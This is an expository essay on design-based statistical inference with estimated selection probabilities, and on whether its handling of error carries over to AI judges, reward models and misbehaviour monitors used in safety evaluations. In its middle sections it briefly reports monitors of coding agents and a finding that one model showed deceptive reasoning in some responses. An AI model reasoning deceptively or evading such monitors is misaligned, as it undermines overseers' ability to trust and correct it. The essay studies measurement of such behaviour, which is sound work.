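# Design-based inference with estimated probabilities, and whether its handling of uncertainty transfers to learned reward and oversight models

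## What is design-based inference, and what does a learned score do in an AI evaluation?

Design-based inference draws statistical conclusions about a fixed, listed set of units, called the finite population. It treats the units' properties as fixed numbers, even when they are unknown, and chance enters only through the procedure that selects which units to observe or treat. For example, someone can estimate the average income of a town's 8,000 households from a random sample of 400 without a theory of how incomes arise. The calculation uses only the probabilities with which the sampling procedure selects households. Jerzy Neyman developed the approach for experiments in 1923 and for surveys in 1934, and probability sampling is still central to the work of national statistical offices.

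A similar-looking problem arises in AI evaluation. A developer stores thousands of a model's outputs, uses a second model to score each one, and publishes the share that fails. The second model makes mistakes, so the published share contains an error that counting more outputs won't reveal. Design-based inference also often relies on a fitted model, because the selection probabilities are often unknown and have to be estimated. *Propensity Score Propagation* (Heng, Shen and Guo, 2026) proposes a general way to carry that fitted model's error through to the final confidence interval. Whether the idea also works for a model that scores outputs depends on how the role of a score compares with that of a selection probability.

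### Where the randomness sits

Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, trace two ideas of a population back to the beginnings of statistics. Neyman, and Arthur Bowley after him, thought of a sample as n units taken from a population of N. Student in 1908 and Ronald Fisher in 1930 thought of data as draws from an infinite population, which, Student noted, "need not actually exist". Super-population inference, the modern form of this second idea, treats the observed units as random draws from a larger, hypothetical population and is used to draw conclusions about that population. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, call such sources of randomness "largely allegorical".

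Aronow and colleagues illustrate the design-based alternative with a list of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia. A researcher wants to estimate the average number of members that the groups report today, so she puts the ten in random order and surveys the first three. Each group has a selection probability of 3/10. Repeating the procedure could select different groups, but the ten membership figures would stay the same. They stress that this assumes the number a group reports does not depend on whether the researcher reached it first or third, or on which other groups took part.

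The choice between the two kinds of inference matters most when the data cover the whole population. Heng and colleagues give the example of a policy study of all US counties. These counties were not drawn from a larger population, and few readers of the study will want an interval for a hypothetical one. In a simple randomised experiment, both kinds of inference can give the same interval from the same formula, and they then differ only in which quantity the interval estimates and what guarantee comes with it.

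### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

Number the units from 1 to N and write y_i for the fixed outcome of unit i. Let Z_i equal 1 if the procedure selects unit i and 0 if it does not, and let p_i be the selection probability, the chance that Z_i equals 1. (The literature on causes and treatments calls p_i the propensity score.) The target is the population mean, and the standard estimator of it, named after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, is

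$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Z_i\,y_i}{p_i}.$$

Each selected unit gets the weight 1/p_i. A unit with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten units of the population, itself and nine others like it that the procedure passed over. The estimator is unbiased when the p_i are known, and the proof takes two lines, since only Z_i is random and its expected value is p_i:

$$E[\hat\theta] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E[Z_i]\,y_i}{p_i}$$

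$$= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i\,y_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i.$$

Nothing in this argument concerns the distribution of the outcomes. They may be skewed, clustered or bizarre.

The variance depends on how the selections hang together. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, give a general formula that needs the joint selection probability of every pair of units, and the rebel-group survey would need it, because choosing one group there lowers the chances of the rest. If the procedure decides on each unit independently, the pairs drop out. The true variance and an unbiased estimator of it are then

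$$V = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\,y_i^2, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Z_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{p_i^2}\,y_i^2.$$

In large samples the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of V̂ gives an approximate 95% interval.

In an invented example, an inspector wants to estimate what share of 1,000 firms, 100 large and 900 small, had a workplace accident last year. The inspector visits each large firm with probability 0.5 and each small one with probability 0.1, independently. The visits cover 50 large firms, 20 of which had an accident, and 90 small firms, 18 of which did. The raw share is 38 of 140, or 27%, which is too high because large firms are overrepresented in the sample and had accidents more often. Dividing each accident count by the probability of a visit gives an estimate of 20/0.5 + 18/0.1 = 220 firms, or 22%. The standard error is 4.1 percentage points,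 and the 95% interval is about 14% to 30%.

### Positivity, ignorability and coverage

The small firms contribute 1,620 of the 1,660 units in that variance sum. Low selection probabilities increase the variance, and positivity is the requirement that no p_i is too close to 0. A selected unit with p_i = 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimate changes greatly depending on whether that unit enters the sample. If p_i is exactly 0, the method fails. Dagdoug and Haziza mention web surveys, which give households without internet access no chance of selection. For treatments, the probability must also stay away from 1, because the comparison group gets weights of 1/(1 − p_i). A researcher can drop the units with extreme probabilities, but the conclusion then applies to a smaller population.

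Ignorability is the assumption that, given the recorded covariates (the background facts available for every unit, such as age or region), selection does not depend on the outcome. In an income survey, for example, two households with the same recorded age, region and size must be equally likely to respond, whatever their incomes. If the richer household is more likely to refuse, weights built from age, region and size cannot correct the resulting bias. When the researcher draws the sample by a known procedure, ignorability holds by construction. When people decide whether to respond, it has to be partly assumed, because testing it would require the missing incomes.

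Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value over repetitions. Here, a repetition means running the selection again on the same units with the same outcomes. Heng and colleagues require a 95% interval to reach at least 95% coverage, as N grows, for every fixed population that meets some regularity conditions, such as bounded outcomes. The usual super-population guarantee also averages over possible populations. Suppose an interval always contained the true value in half of the possible populations and contained it 90% of the time in the other half. Its coverage would average 95%, which meets the super-population guarantee but not the design-based one, and anyone whose population was in the second half would get only 90% coverage.

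### Reward models, judges and monitors

A learned score is the number or verdict that a trained model gives to an AI system's output. It stands in for a reference label, which is the judgement the score should predict, usually made by a careful human. Three kinds of model produce most learned scores.

Reward models come out of chatbot training, where they supply the signal that the chatbot learns to increase. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), the version that returns a single number is still standard when developers train on human feedback. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), researchers started from a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a layer that outputs one number r, and adjusted the whole so that the recorded preferences became as probable as possible under the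 Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores affects the predicted preference. Scores of 7 and 5 imply that people prefer the first response 88% of the time, and so do scores of 107 and 105. An average reward of 5 over a batch of outputs therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". To get a rate from a reward model, an evaluator has to pick a threshold or count how often one system's responses outscore another's. Generative reward models, as *CAMEL* (2026) describes them, produce their preference as text. They can show some of their reasoning, but they take more compute to run.

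An AI judge is a general-purpose language model that receives an output with instructions for assessing it and returns a verdict or a grade. The task is usually described in the prompt, so the judge may not have been trained for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known faults, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and observes that most evaluation pipelines either treat the verdicts as ground truth or adjust them with rules of thumb. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, describes judges that check outputs against the company's content policies and another that looks for factual errors. Humans who assessed the same factual claims agreed with the factual-error judge 75% of the time. But when staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more errors than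 the humans had, which suggests that a quick human opinion is not always good enough to serve as the reference label.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an AI agent's tool use and internal reasoning after a session and passes suspicious cases to people. The monitor in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) assigns a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that humans had placed at severity 3, it returned 3 or higher in 97.6% of runs, with ten runs per transcript. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. The first result is encouraging, but repeated runs on the same transcript don't count as separate cases, and 21 transcripts are too few to tell us much about rare kinds of failure.

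### From scores to a published rate

Turning scores into a rate is mostly counting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used a judge with a fixed prompt to check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies flagged for each kind was their forecast of its rate after release. They then applied the same judges to real traffic after release and compared the rates. They state that the reported rates are outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect. The comparison cannot detect every imperfection. If a judge wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies before and after release, it inflates both rates alike, and the forecast still looks accurate.

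Careful wording tends to get lost when others report the results. OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 "would be marked as potentially violating" its harassment policy, so the figure measures marks rather than confirmed violations. The think tank AEI, summarising the earlier GPT-5 report, wrote that OpenAI's o3 model "had deceptive reasoning in about 4.8 percent of responses". That figure came from a monitor with 81% precision and 84% recall, which means that about one flag in five was a false alarm and the monitor missed about one real case in six.

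These errors do not generally cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, likewise finds that raw judge outputs are a systematically biased measure of performance. Adding test cases does not remove the bias, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge accepts an answer.

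### Ten thousand stored outputs

Suppose a developer has stored 10,000 outputs of a model, and an AI judge reads all of them and flags 1,200 as policy violations. Let s_i = 1 if the judge flags output i, and y_i = 1 if a careful human would call it a violation. The developer knows every s_i and their mean, 12%, but wants to know the unknown mean of the y_i, which is the true share of violations among these 10,000 outputs.

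The same 1,200 flags are consistent with many true shares of violations. There might be 800 violations, of which the judge flagged 720, along with 480 harmless outputs. Or there might be 1,800 violations, of which it flagged 1,080, along with 120 harmless outputs. The flagged share is 12% in both cases, but the true share is 8% in the first and 18% in the second.

The textbook error bar does not measure this gap. It treats the outputs as independent draws from a super-population and gives 12% plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, an interval for how often the judge would flag outputs from the same source. That may interest someone concerned with future outputs. For the stored outputs, the design-based standard error of the flagged share is exactly zero, because the judge read every output, so every selection probability is 1 and each factor 1 − p_i in the variance formula is 0. The 12% may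 still be far from the truth. An audit, in which humans label a sample of outputs drawn with known probabilities, would provide new information about the y_i, but the developer has not run one. That leaves the question of what uncertainty should accompany the 12%.

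## What changes when selection probabilities are estimated instead of known?

The developer's 12% depends on a fitted model, as do many ordinary survey estimates, because analysts often don't know the selection probabilities. For example, they don't know the chance that a given visitor to a website will fill in its questionnaire, and US states aren't randomly assigned to raise their minimum wage. The analyst therefore fits a model that predicts selection from the covariates, often a logistic regression, and puts the fitted probabilities into the Horvitz-Thompson formula. The resulting estimate is often better than one based on the true probabilities, even though fitting the model adds a source of error.

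### A thousand units and a fair coin

Take 1,000 units, of which 900 have outcome 1 and 100 have outcome 0. A fair coin decides whether each unit enters the sample, so every selection probability is 0.5. With that true value, the variance formula for independent selection gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimator a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000^2}\cdot\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}\cdot 900}=0.030.$$

Now suppose the analyst ignores the coin and uses the observed sampling fraction, the number of selected units divided by 1,000. The estimator then reduces to the mean of the sampled outcomes. Its standard error depends on how far the outcomes lie from their mean of 0.9, where the first one depended on how far they lie from zero:

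$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000^2}\cdot\frac{1-0.5}{0.5}\,\bigl(900\cdot 0.1^2+100\cdot 0.9^2\bigr)}\approx 0.0095.$$

The reason is that the coin rarely selects exactly 500 units. If it selects 520 and 468 of them (exactly 90%) have outcome 1, dividing by the true probability gives 468/0.5 = 936 units, or 93.6% of the population. The extra 3.6 points arise only because the sample is 20 units larger than expected. Dividing by the observed fraction gives 468/0.52 = 900 units, or 90%. This removes the variation caused by sample size, which accounts for nine-tenths of the original variance.

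How much it helps to use the observed fraction instead of the true probability depends on the outcomes. If only 10% of the units had outcome 1, the standard error would fall only from 0.010 to 0.0095.

*Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* (2020) explains that weights from estimated probabilities correct for chance imbalances in the sample. Knowing the true probabilities is not a handicap, because an analyst who knows them can make a similar correction by comparing them with the rates at which units actually entered the sample. An analyst who simply divides by a known probability, such as 0.5, and ignores the observed rate wastes information.

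### The gain as a projection

The same thing happens with covariates. Let x_i be the list of covariates of unit i, including a constant, and let the logistic model be p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−β′x_i)), with unknown coefficients β. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses β so that the sum of (Z_i − p_i)x_i over all units is zero. For example, if one covariate marks people over 65, their fitted probabilities add up to the number of people over 65 in the sample.

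At the true probabilities that sum is usually not zero. Call its average S:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Z_i-p_i)\,x_i.$$

S measures how far the make-up of the sample has drifted from its expected make-up, and the Horvitz-Thompson error tends to move with it. If older people have higher outcomes and too many of them enter the sample, the estimate comes out too high. In large samples, using the fitted probabilities changes the error as follows:

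$$\hat\theta_{\text{est}}-\theta\;\approx\;(\hat\theta_{\text{true}}-\theta)-b'J^{-1}S,$$

$$b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i'.$$

The vector b describes how strongly the estimate reacts to a small change in β, apart from the sign. It is also N times the covariance between the Horvitz-Thompson error and S, while J is N times the variance of S. The subtracted term is therefore the best linear prediction of the error from the imbalances. In geometric language it is the projection of the error onto S, and what remains is uncorrelated with S. The variances then follow Pythagoras's theorem:

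$$V_{\text{est}}=V_{\text{true}}-\frac1N\,b'J^{-1}b.$$

The last term, which is subtracted, is never negative, so to this order of approximation, using estimated probabilities never gives a larger variance than using the known ones. In the coin example, the only covariate is the constant, b is 0.45 and J is 0.25, so the formula subtracts 0.00081 from a variance of 0.0009, as before.

James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao developed the general theory for missing data in 1994. Lunceford and Davidian (2004), in *Stratification and weighting via the propensity score*, brought weighting to medical statisticians by comparing it with stratification, which groups units by their fitted probabilities. Su, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, derive the corresponding variance formula for treatment effects. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference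 with Multiple Treatments* (2018) extends the projection argument to more than two treatments. *Tuning-parameter-free optimal propensity score matching approach for causal inference* (2022) notes that matching on estimated probabilities also gives smaller large-sample variances than matching on true ones. Su and colleagues assume a super-population, but the argument above needs only random selection, so it also works when the outcomes are fixed.

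A more flexible model can gain more. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, showed that weighting by a nonparametric estimate, one that does not fix the shape of the model in advance, is efficient: in large samples it reaches the lowest variance that the problem allows. Weighting by the true probabilities generally does not. Their expanded proof, in *Addendum to “Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects”* (2002), separates the ordinary error of each unit from the term that estimation adds. With m(x) for the average outcome among units with covariates x, the two together are

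$$\frac{Z_iy_i}{p_i}-\theta-\frac{m(x_i)}{p_i}(Z_i-p_i)\;=\;m(x_i)-\theta+\frac{Z_i\,\bigl(y_i-m(x_i)\bigr)}{p_i}.$$

On the right, the factor 1/p_i multiplies only the part of the outcome that the covariates don't predict. The analyst gets this benefit without fitting an outcome model. Su and colleagues describe the fitted selection model as implicitly approximating the outcome function.

### When estimation does harm

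All of this assumes that the selection model is correct. Suppose 500 young users of a website all use a certain feature and answer a survey with probability 0.8, while 500 older users never use it and answer with probability 0.2. An analyst who leaves age out of the model fits the same probability for every user, about 0.5. About 400 young users reply, so the analyst estimates that 400/0.5 = 800 of the 1,000 users, or 80%, use the feature, when the true share is 50%. If the model includes age, the fitted probabilities are near 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is near 50%.

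A correct model can fail too if it has too many covariates. Su and colleagues show that fitting d coefficients to n units creates a bias of order d/n, while the random error is of order 1/√n. The bias is negligible by comparison only when n is large relative to d², up to constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 covariates, d² is 10,000. Their corrected estimator subtracts an estimate of the bias and only requires n to be large relative to d^1.5, which is 1,000 in the same example.

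The model must also be regular, which roughly means that its estimates vary smoothly with the data and approach the truth at the usual 1/√n rate. Logistic regression with a few covariates qualifies. Machine-learning methods such as boosted trees often don't, because they pull extreme probabilities towards the middle and may approach the truth more slowly. Hirano and colleagues address this for their own estimator by assuming enough smoothness. Without an assumption of this kind, the projection argument doesn't guarantee that the leftover bias is small.

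### Plug-in intervals and joint equations

The easiest way to get an interval is to use the fitted probabilities in the formulas for known ones. This plug-in interval can cover the true value too often or too rarely. In the coin example with 520 selected units, its standard error is 0.029, about three times the correct one, because the formula still includes variation in sample size that the estimator has removed. With a flexible or incorrect model, the greater danger is bias, which shifts the centre of the interval without changing its width. Heng and colleagues found coverage far below 95% when the probabilities were estimated with boosted trees.

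Pimentel and Huang (2022), in *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs*, limit how far estimated probabilities can raise the error rate of tests of whether a treatment has any effect. If the nominal error rate is 5%, the true rate is at most 5% plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions of treatments, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A distance of 0.03 thus caps the error rate at 8%. The distance covers all the assignments jointly, so small errors in individual probabilities can add up as the study grows. The paper's proof that the excess disappears therefore requires fitting the probabilities on a separate sample that grows faster than the one under analysis. Few studies are organised this way, although it suits cases in which treatments and covariates are easy to collect and outcomes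 take much more work, as when researchers have to read through medical charts. In the paper's simulations, fitting the probabilities on the study data instead of a much larger separate sample made little difference.

A more careful method solves for the selection model and the target together. For a population mean, the analyst stacks the equations that fit β on top of the Horvitz-Thompson equation:

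$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi_i(\beta,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\begin{pmatrix}\bigl(Z_i-p(x_i;\beta)\bigr)\,x_i\\[4pt]\dfrac{Z_iy_i}{p(x_i;\beta)}-\theta\end{pmatrix}=0.$$

The solution is the same as when the analyst fits β first and weights afterwards. The advantage lies in the variance. Statisticians call estimators of this kind M-estimators, and their variance has a "sandwich" form:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1N\,A^{-1}B\,(A^{-1})'.$$

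The matrix A measures how sensitive each equation is to each unknown, including how much the mean responds to an error in β. B contains the variances of the ψ_i and the covariances between their rows. Those covariances account for the efficiency gain, so the result in the coin example is 0.0095 rather than 0.029.

For a fixed population, B must include only the variation from random selection. The usual super-population sandwich also includes variation from redrawing the outcomes, and it gives 0.0134 in the coin example. Alberto Abadie and colleagues drew this distinction for regression in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017), and Ruonan Xu extended the finite-population theory to M-estimators in 2021. A fixed population does not grow, so large-sample arguments usually use a sequence of ever larger finite populations, each with its own fixed outcomes,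 as *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) does.

Treatment effects are harder to handle because each unit has two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and the data never reveal both, even if they cover the entire population. *Randomization-Based Inference for Average Treatment Effects in Inexactly Matched Observational Studies* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) stacks one equation for the mean outcome with treatment and another for the mean without it. Removing the surplus from the ordinary sandwich variance estimate exactly would require knowing how much the effect varies from unit to unit. Nobody can observe that variation, so design-based intervals for treatment effects are usually somewhat too wide.

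When Pimentel and Huang tried joint equations, the variances were often almost identical to the plug-in ones or slightly smaller, and the tests performed almost identically. They kept the simpler plug-in. Zhu and colleagues also report good results for plug-in intervals in their simulations. These findings fit the projection argument that ignoring the estimation step has little effect or makes the inference conservative when the selection model is good. Joint equations don't fix a poor model, and Heng and colleagues add that the equations mostly require a parametric model, with a fixed list of coefficients. Boosted trees have no such list from which to build the equations. Joint equations also require a new variance formula for each new problem.

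### Resampling and Bayesian draws

The bootstrap estimates the standard error by computation instead of algebra. The analyst draws N units with replacement from the data, refits the selection model, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results serves as the standard error. Guido Imbens's 2004 review, *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Exogeneity*, contains the main objection to using the bootstrap for a fixed population, which Heng and colleagues quote: "the estimand itself changes across bootstrap samples." A resample of all US counties includes some twice or more and omits over a third, so its average effect differs from that of the real set of counties.

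In the coin example, resampling the 1,000 units gives a standard error of about 0.0134, the super-population figure. Half of the variance comes from the selection of units. The other half arises because the share of ones varies between resamples, although it is fixed at 90% in the real population. Here the analyst could estimate the unwanted half and subtract it, because the sample shows how much the outcomes vary. For treatment effects, the unwanted part depends on how much individual effects vary, which the analyst can't observe because only one potential outcome is seen for each unit. According to Heng and colleagues, Imbens and Konrad Menzel showed in 2021 that bootstrap intervals for causal effects typically need a hypothetical super-population even when the propensity score is a known function of the covariates.

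Bayesian analysts express their doubt about β as a probability distribution. They start from a prior and multiply it by the likelihood of the observed selections. If the outcome model uses the fitted selection probability as a predictor, a joint analysis multiplies by a further factor:

$$P(\beta\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(\beta)\;\times\;P(Z\mid x,\beta)\;\times\;P\bigl(y\mid Z,\,p(x;\beta)\bigr).$$

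Because of the last factor, the outcomes influence which selection probabilities look plausible. Statisticians disagree about whether to allow this outcome feedback. Defenders point out that Bayes' rule requires it under a joint model, and that without the factor the result is no longer that model's posterior. Critics reply that β should describe how selection worked. If the outcome model is wrong, β may shift to fit the outcomes better, and the fitted probabilities then stop balancing the covariates. Corwin Zigler and colleagues showed in 2013 that feedback can produce poor effect estimates unless the outcome model also adjusts for the individual covariates. A common alternative is to "cut" the feedback by estimating β from the selections alone and using the resulting draws in the outcome stage. Design-based inference doesn't use the disputed factor, because it assigns outcomes no likelihood.

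Even after cutting the feedback, we still have to decide how to combine the two kinds of error. In the coin example, plausible values of p have a standard deviation of about 0.016 around 0.52, and the resulting estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.027. Adding the variance of these estimates to the plug-in variance gives a standard error of 0.040, more than four times the correct value. Adding the variances treats the two errors as independent and so counts the same variation twice. The errors partly cancel, because a sample that is too large by chance raises both the count of ones and the fitted probability.

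### Double machine learning

If boosted trees or neural networks supply the probabilities, double machine learning is a popular choice. It fits the outcome prediction m(x) as well as the selection probability p(x), and combines them in the form that Hirano and colleagues' formula suggests:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\hat m(x_i)+\frac{Z_i\,\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\bigr)}{\hat p(x_i)}\right\}.$$

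A small error in one fit now has almost no effect if the other fit is good, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. If the fitted probabilities are 10% off and the outcome predictions are off by 0.1, the bias is about 0.01 at most. The method also uses cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each unit's values with models fitted to the other parts, so that no model predicts a unit it may have memorised.

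The product argument treats outcomes as random, which is a problem for design-based inference. In a super-population, the departures y_i − m(x_i) average to zero among units with the same covariates, so they do not tend to correlate with the errors in the fitted probabilities. In a fixed population, the departures are constants, and some populations will have large positive ones exactly where a flexible model underestimates the probability of selection. In those populations, the bias need not shrink with the product of the errors. Heng and colleagues therefore regard the method's guarantee as a super-population one, although the method may still work well on a given dataset.

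### Matching and its bias

Researchers use matching to try to reconstruct a randomised experiment from observational data. They pair each treated unit with an untreated one that has similar covariates, then analyse the pairs as if a coin flip had decided which member got the treatment. This is correct if both members have identical covariates and ignorability holds, because each then had a one-half chance of being the treated member, whatever the original probabilities were, and those probabilities don't need to be estimated.

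Exact matches are rare when covariates are numerous or continuous. Suppose one member of a pair had a treatment probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Pimentel and Huang give the chance that the first is the treated one, given that exactly one of them is:

$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.6/0.4+0.4/0.6}\approx 0.69.$$

Suppose the treatment has no effect, and the first member's outcome is 10 and the second's is 6. If a fair coin decided which member was treated, the expected difference between treated and untreated would be zero. With the actual probabilities, it is (0.69 − 0.31) × 4, or about 1.5. If higher treatment probabilities go with higher outcomes in most pairs, adding more pairs does not remove the bias.

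Larger studies don't necessarily bring closer matches either. If 100 people have the same covariates and a treatment probability of 0.7, and 70 of them get the treatment, only 30 are left as untreated matches. When each untreated person can be matched only once, at least 40 of the treated people need matches from outside the group, and those matches will often have lower treatment probabilities. Pimentel and Huang also mention studies that match patients within hospitals. Adding hospitals enlarges such a study but doesn't add candidates within any one hospital. Zhu and colleagues describe the routine practice of accepting a match once it meets some balance criterion, such as a standardised difference below 0.2 on each covariate. This practice can leave substantial bias.

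Both papers correct the analysis by replacing one-half with the unequal treatment probabilities in each pair. Pimentel and Huang use these probabilities in a randomisation test and focus on treatments that add the same amount to every outcome. Zhu and colleagues weight by them to estimate the average of an effect that may vary between people, and they prove that the weighted estimator is unbiased if the true probabilities are known. In practice the researcher has to estimate them, so the analysis still depends on a fitted model, which matching had seemed to avoid.

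Another difficulty remains even with the true probabilities, because the pairs depend on who received the treatment. A treated person with a high treatment probability may end up with a poor partner because few similar people went untreated. Had that person gone untreated, the matching program would probably have formed a different and better pair. Pimentel and Huang call this Z-dependence. Like most of the literature, they treat the pairs as fixed in their main analysis, and they recommend the problem for further study.

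### Unequal probabilities without a model for them

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments*, ask what an analyst can still conclude without estimating the probabilities at all. Every unit may have its own unknown chance of treatment, π_i, and that chance may depend on anything, including the unit's potential outcomes. The analyst simply subtracts the mean outcome of the N₀ untreated units from that of the N₁ treated ones. The expected result is

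$$\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,\tau_i\;+\;\frac{N}{N_0}\cdot\frac{N}{N_1}\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\pi_i,\,y_i(0)\bigr),$$

where τ_i is the effect on unit i and y_i(0) its outcome without treatment. The first term is an average effect that gives more weight to units with a higher chance of treatment, and the second is the bias.

Suppose 25 of 50 states raise their minimum wage. Half of the 50 states each have a 0.7 chance of raising it and would see employment grow by 2% without the change. The other half each have a 0.3 chance and would see growth of 1%. The covariance between these chances and untreated growth is 0.1 and the multiplier is 4, so comparing states that raised the wage with those that didn't gives an estimate that is off by 0.4 percentage points. The bias is zero if the chances are uncorrelated with the untreated outcomes, which is a weaker requirement than equal chances.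 The usual standard errors are then valid in large populations. They may be too large even if every state has the same effect, because a state that was almost certain to act contributes little randomness.

This generality requires the assumption about the covariance, and it leaves the analyst with a target that depends on unknown weights. Comparing changes over time relaxes the assumption somewhat, because the chance of treatment then has to be uncorrelated only with the change each unit would have shown without treatment. If even that is doubtful, Rambachan and Roth suggest reporting how large the covariance would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the minimum-wage example, a covariance of 0.1 would account for the entire apparent gain of 0.4 points.

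## Is a learned score a selection probability or a measurement?

A fitted selection probability and a learned score are both numbers that a trained model assigns to each unit, and either may be wrong. Propensity score propagation, the method that Heng and colleagues propose, handles errors in selection probabilities by re-estimating the probabilities many times, computing an interval from each set of estimates and reporting the union of the intervals. The union is reliable if at least one set of estimates comes close to the true probabilities. This procedure is harder to justify for the scores of a judge or reward model. A score is a measurement that takes the place of the outcome, so its errors affect the estimate differently, and the data usually contain much less information about those errors.

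### Three bias formulas

Suppose an analyst puts estimates p̂_i into the Horvitz-Thompson formula in place of the true p_i. To keep the algebra short, treat the estimates as fixed, as if the analyst had fitted the selection model to a separate dataset. Only Z_i is then random, and its expected value is p_i, so the bias is

$$E[\hat\theta]-\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{E[Z_i]\,y_i}{\hat p_i}-y_i\right)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}-1\right).$$

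In the earlier website survey, the 500 young users replied with probability 0.8, but the analyst's model assigned everyone 0.5. The factor in brackets is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = 0.6 for the young users, and the older users add nothing to the bias because their outcomes are 0. The bias is therefore 500 × 0.6/1,000 = 0.3, which is why the estimate was 80% when the true share was 50%.

Now suppose a developer averages scores r̂_i instead of outcomes. If every output has a score, the calculation involves no sampling at all, and the error is simply

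$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_i-\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat r_i-y_i).$$

For a judge that returns yes or no, this is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by N. In the two earlier cases for the 10,000 stored outputs, the published 12% is 4 points too high in one and 6 points too low in the other.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the same bias in terms of the judge's error rates. If the judge flags a share q₁ of the real violations and passes a share q₀ of the harmless outputs, the expected bias is (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) − (1 − q₁)θ. The two kinds of mistake cancel at only one value of θ, which is 75% for the judge that Lee and colleagues describe.

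A third estimator uses both ingredients. It has the form of the double machine learning estimator, with the score in place of the outcome prediction:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{comb}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\hat r_i+\frac{Z_i\,(y_i-\hat r_i)}{\hat p_i}\right\}.$$

Machine-learning researchers know a version of it as prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic version for a mean is identical to the difference estimator that survey statisticians introduced in 1976. With fixed scores and fixed estimated probabilities, its bias is

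$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\hat r_i+\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}(y_i-\hat r_i)-y_i\right\}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}-1\right)(y_i-\hat r_i).$$

Both earlier formulas are special cases. Setting every score to 0 gives the bias of plain weighting. If no output has any chance of receiving a reference label, as when the developer publishes 12% without an audit, every p_i is 0, each factor in brackets is −1, and the sum becomes the average of r̂_i − y_i.

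### Why known probabilities are enough

When the auditor knows the selection probabilities and uses them, p̂_i equals p_i and every term of the last formula is zero. The estimator is then unbiased for any fixed score, even if the judge is badly biased or someone replaces its verdicts with random numbers. This is because y_i − r̂_i is a fixed number for each output i, and the estimator adds the known average score to an ordinary Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average of these differences.

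*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) relies on this property in its method for annotating documents, and requires only that researchers know the sampling probabilities and keep them above zero. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses the same correction and stresses that the quantity being estimated is still the one humans defined, whatever the model predicts. A poor score still makes the result less precise. The score must also be fixed before the audit draw. If the developer trains it on the audited labels, r̂_i depends on which items are selected, and the short proof no longer applies without a technique such as cross-fitting.

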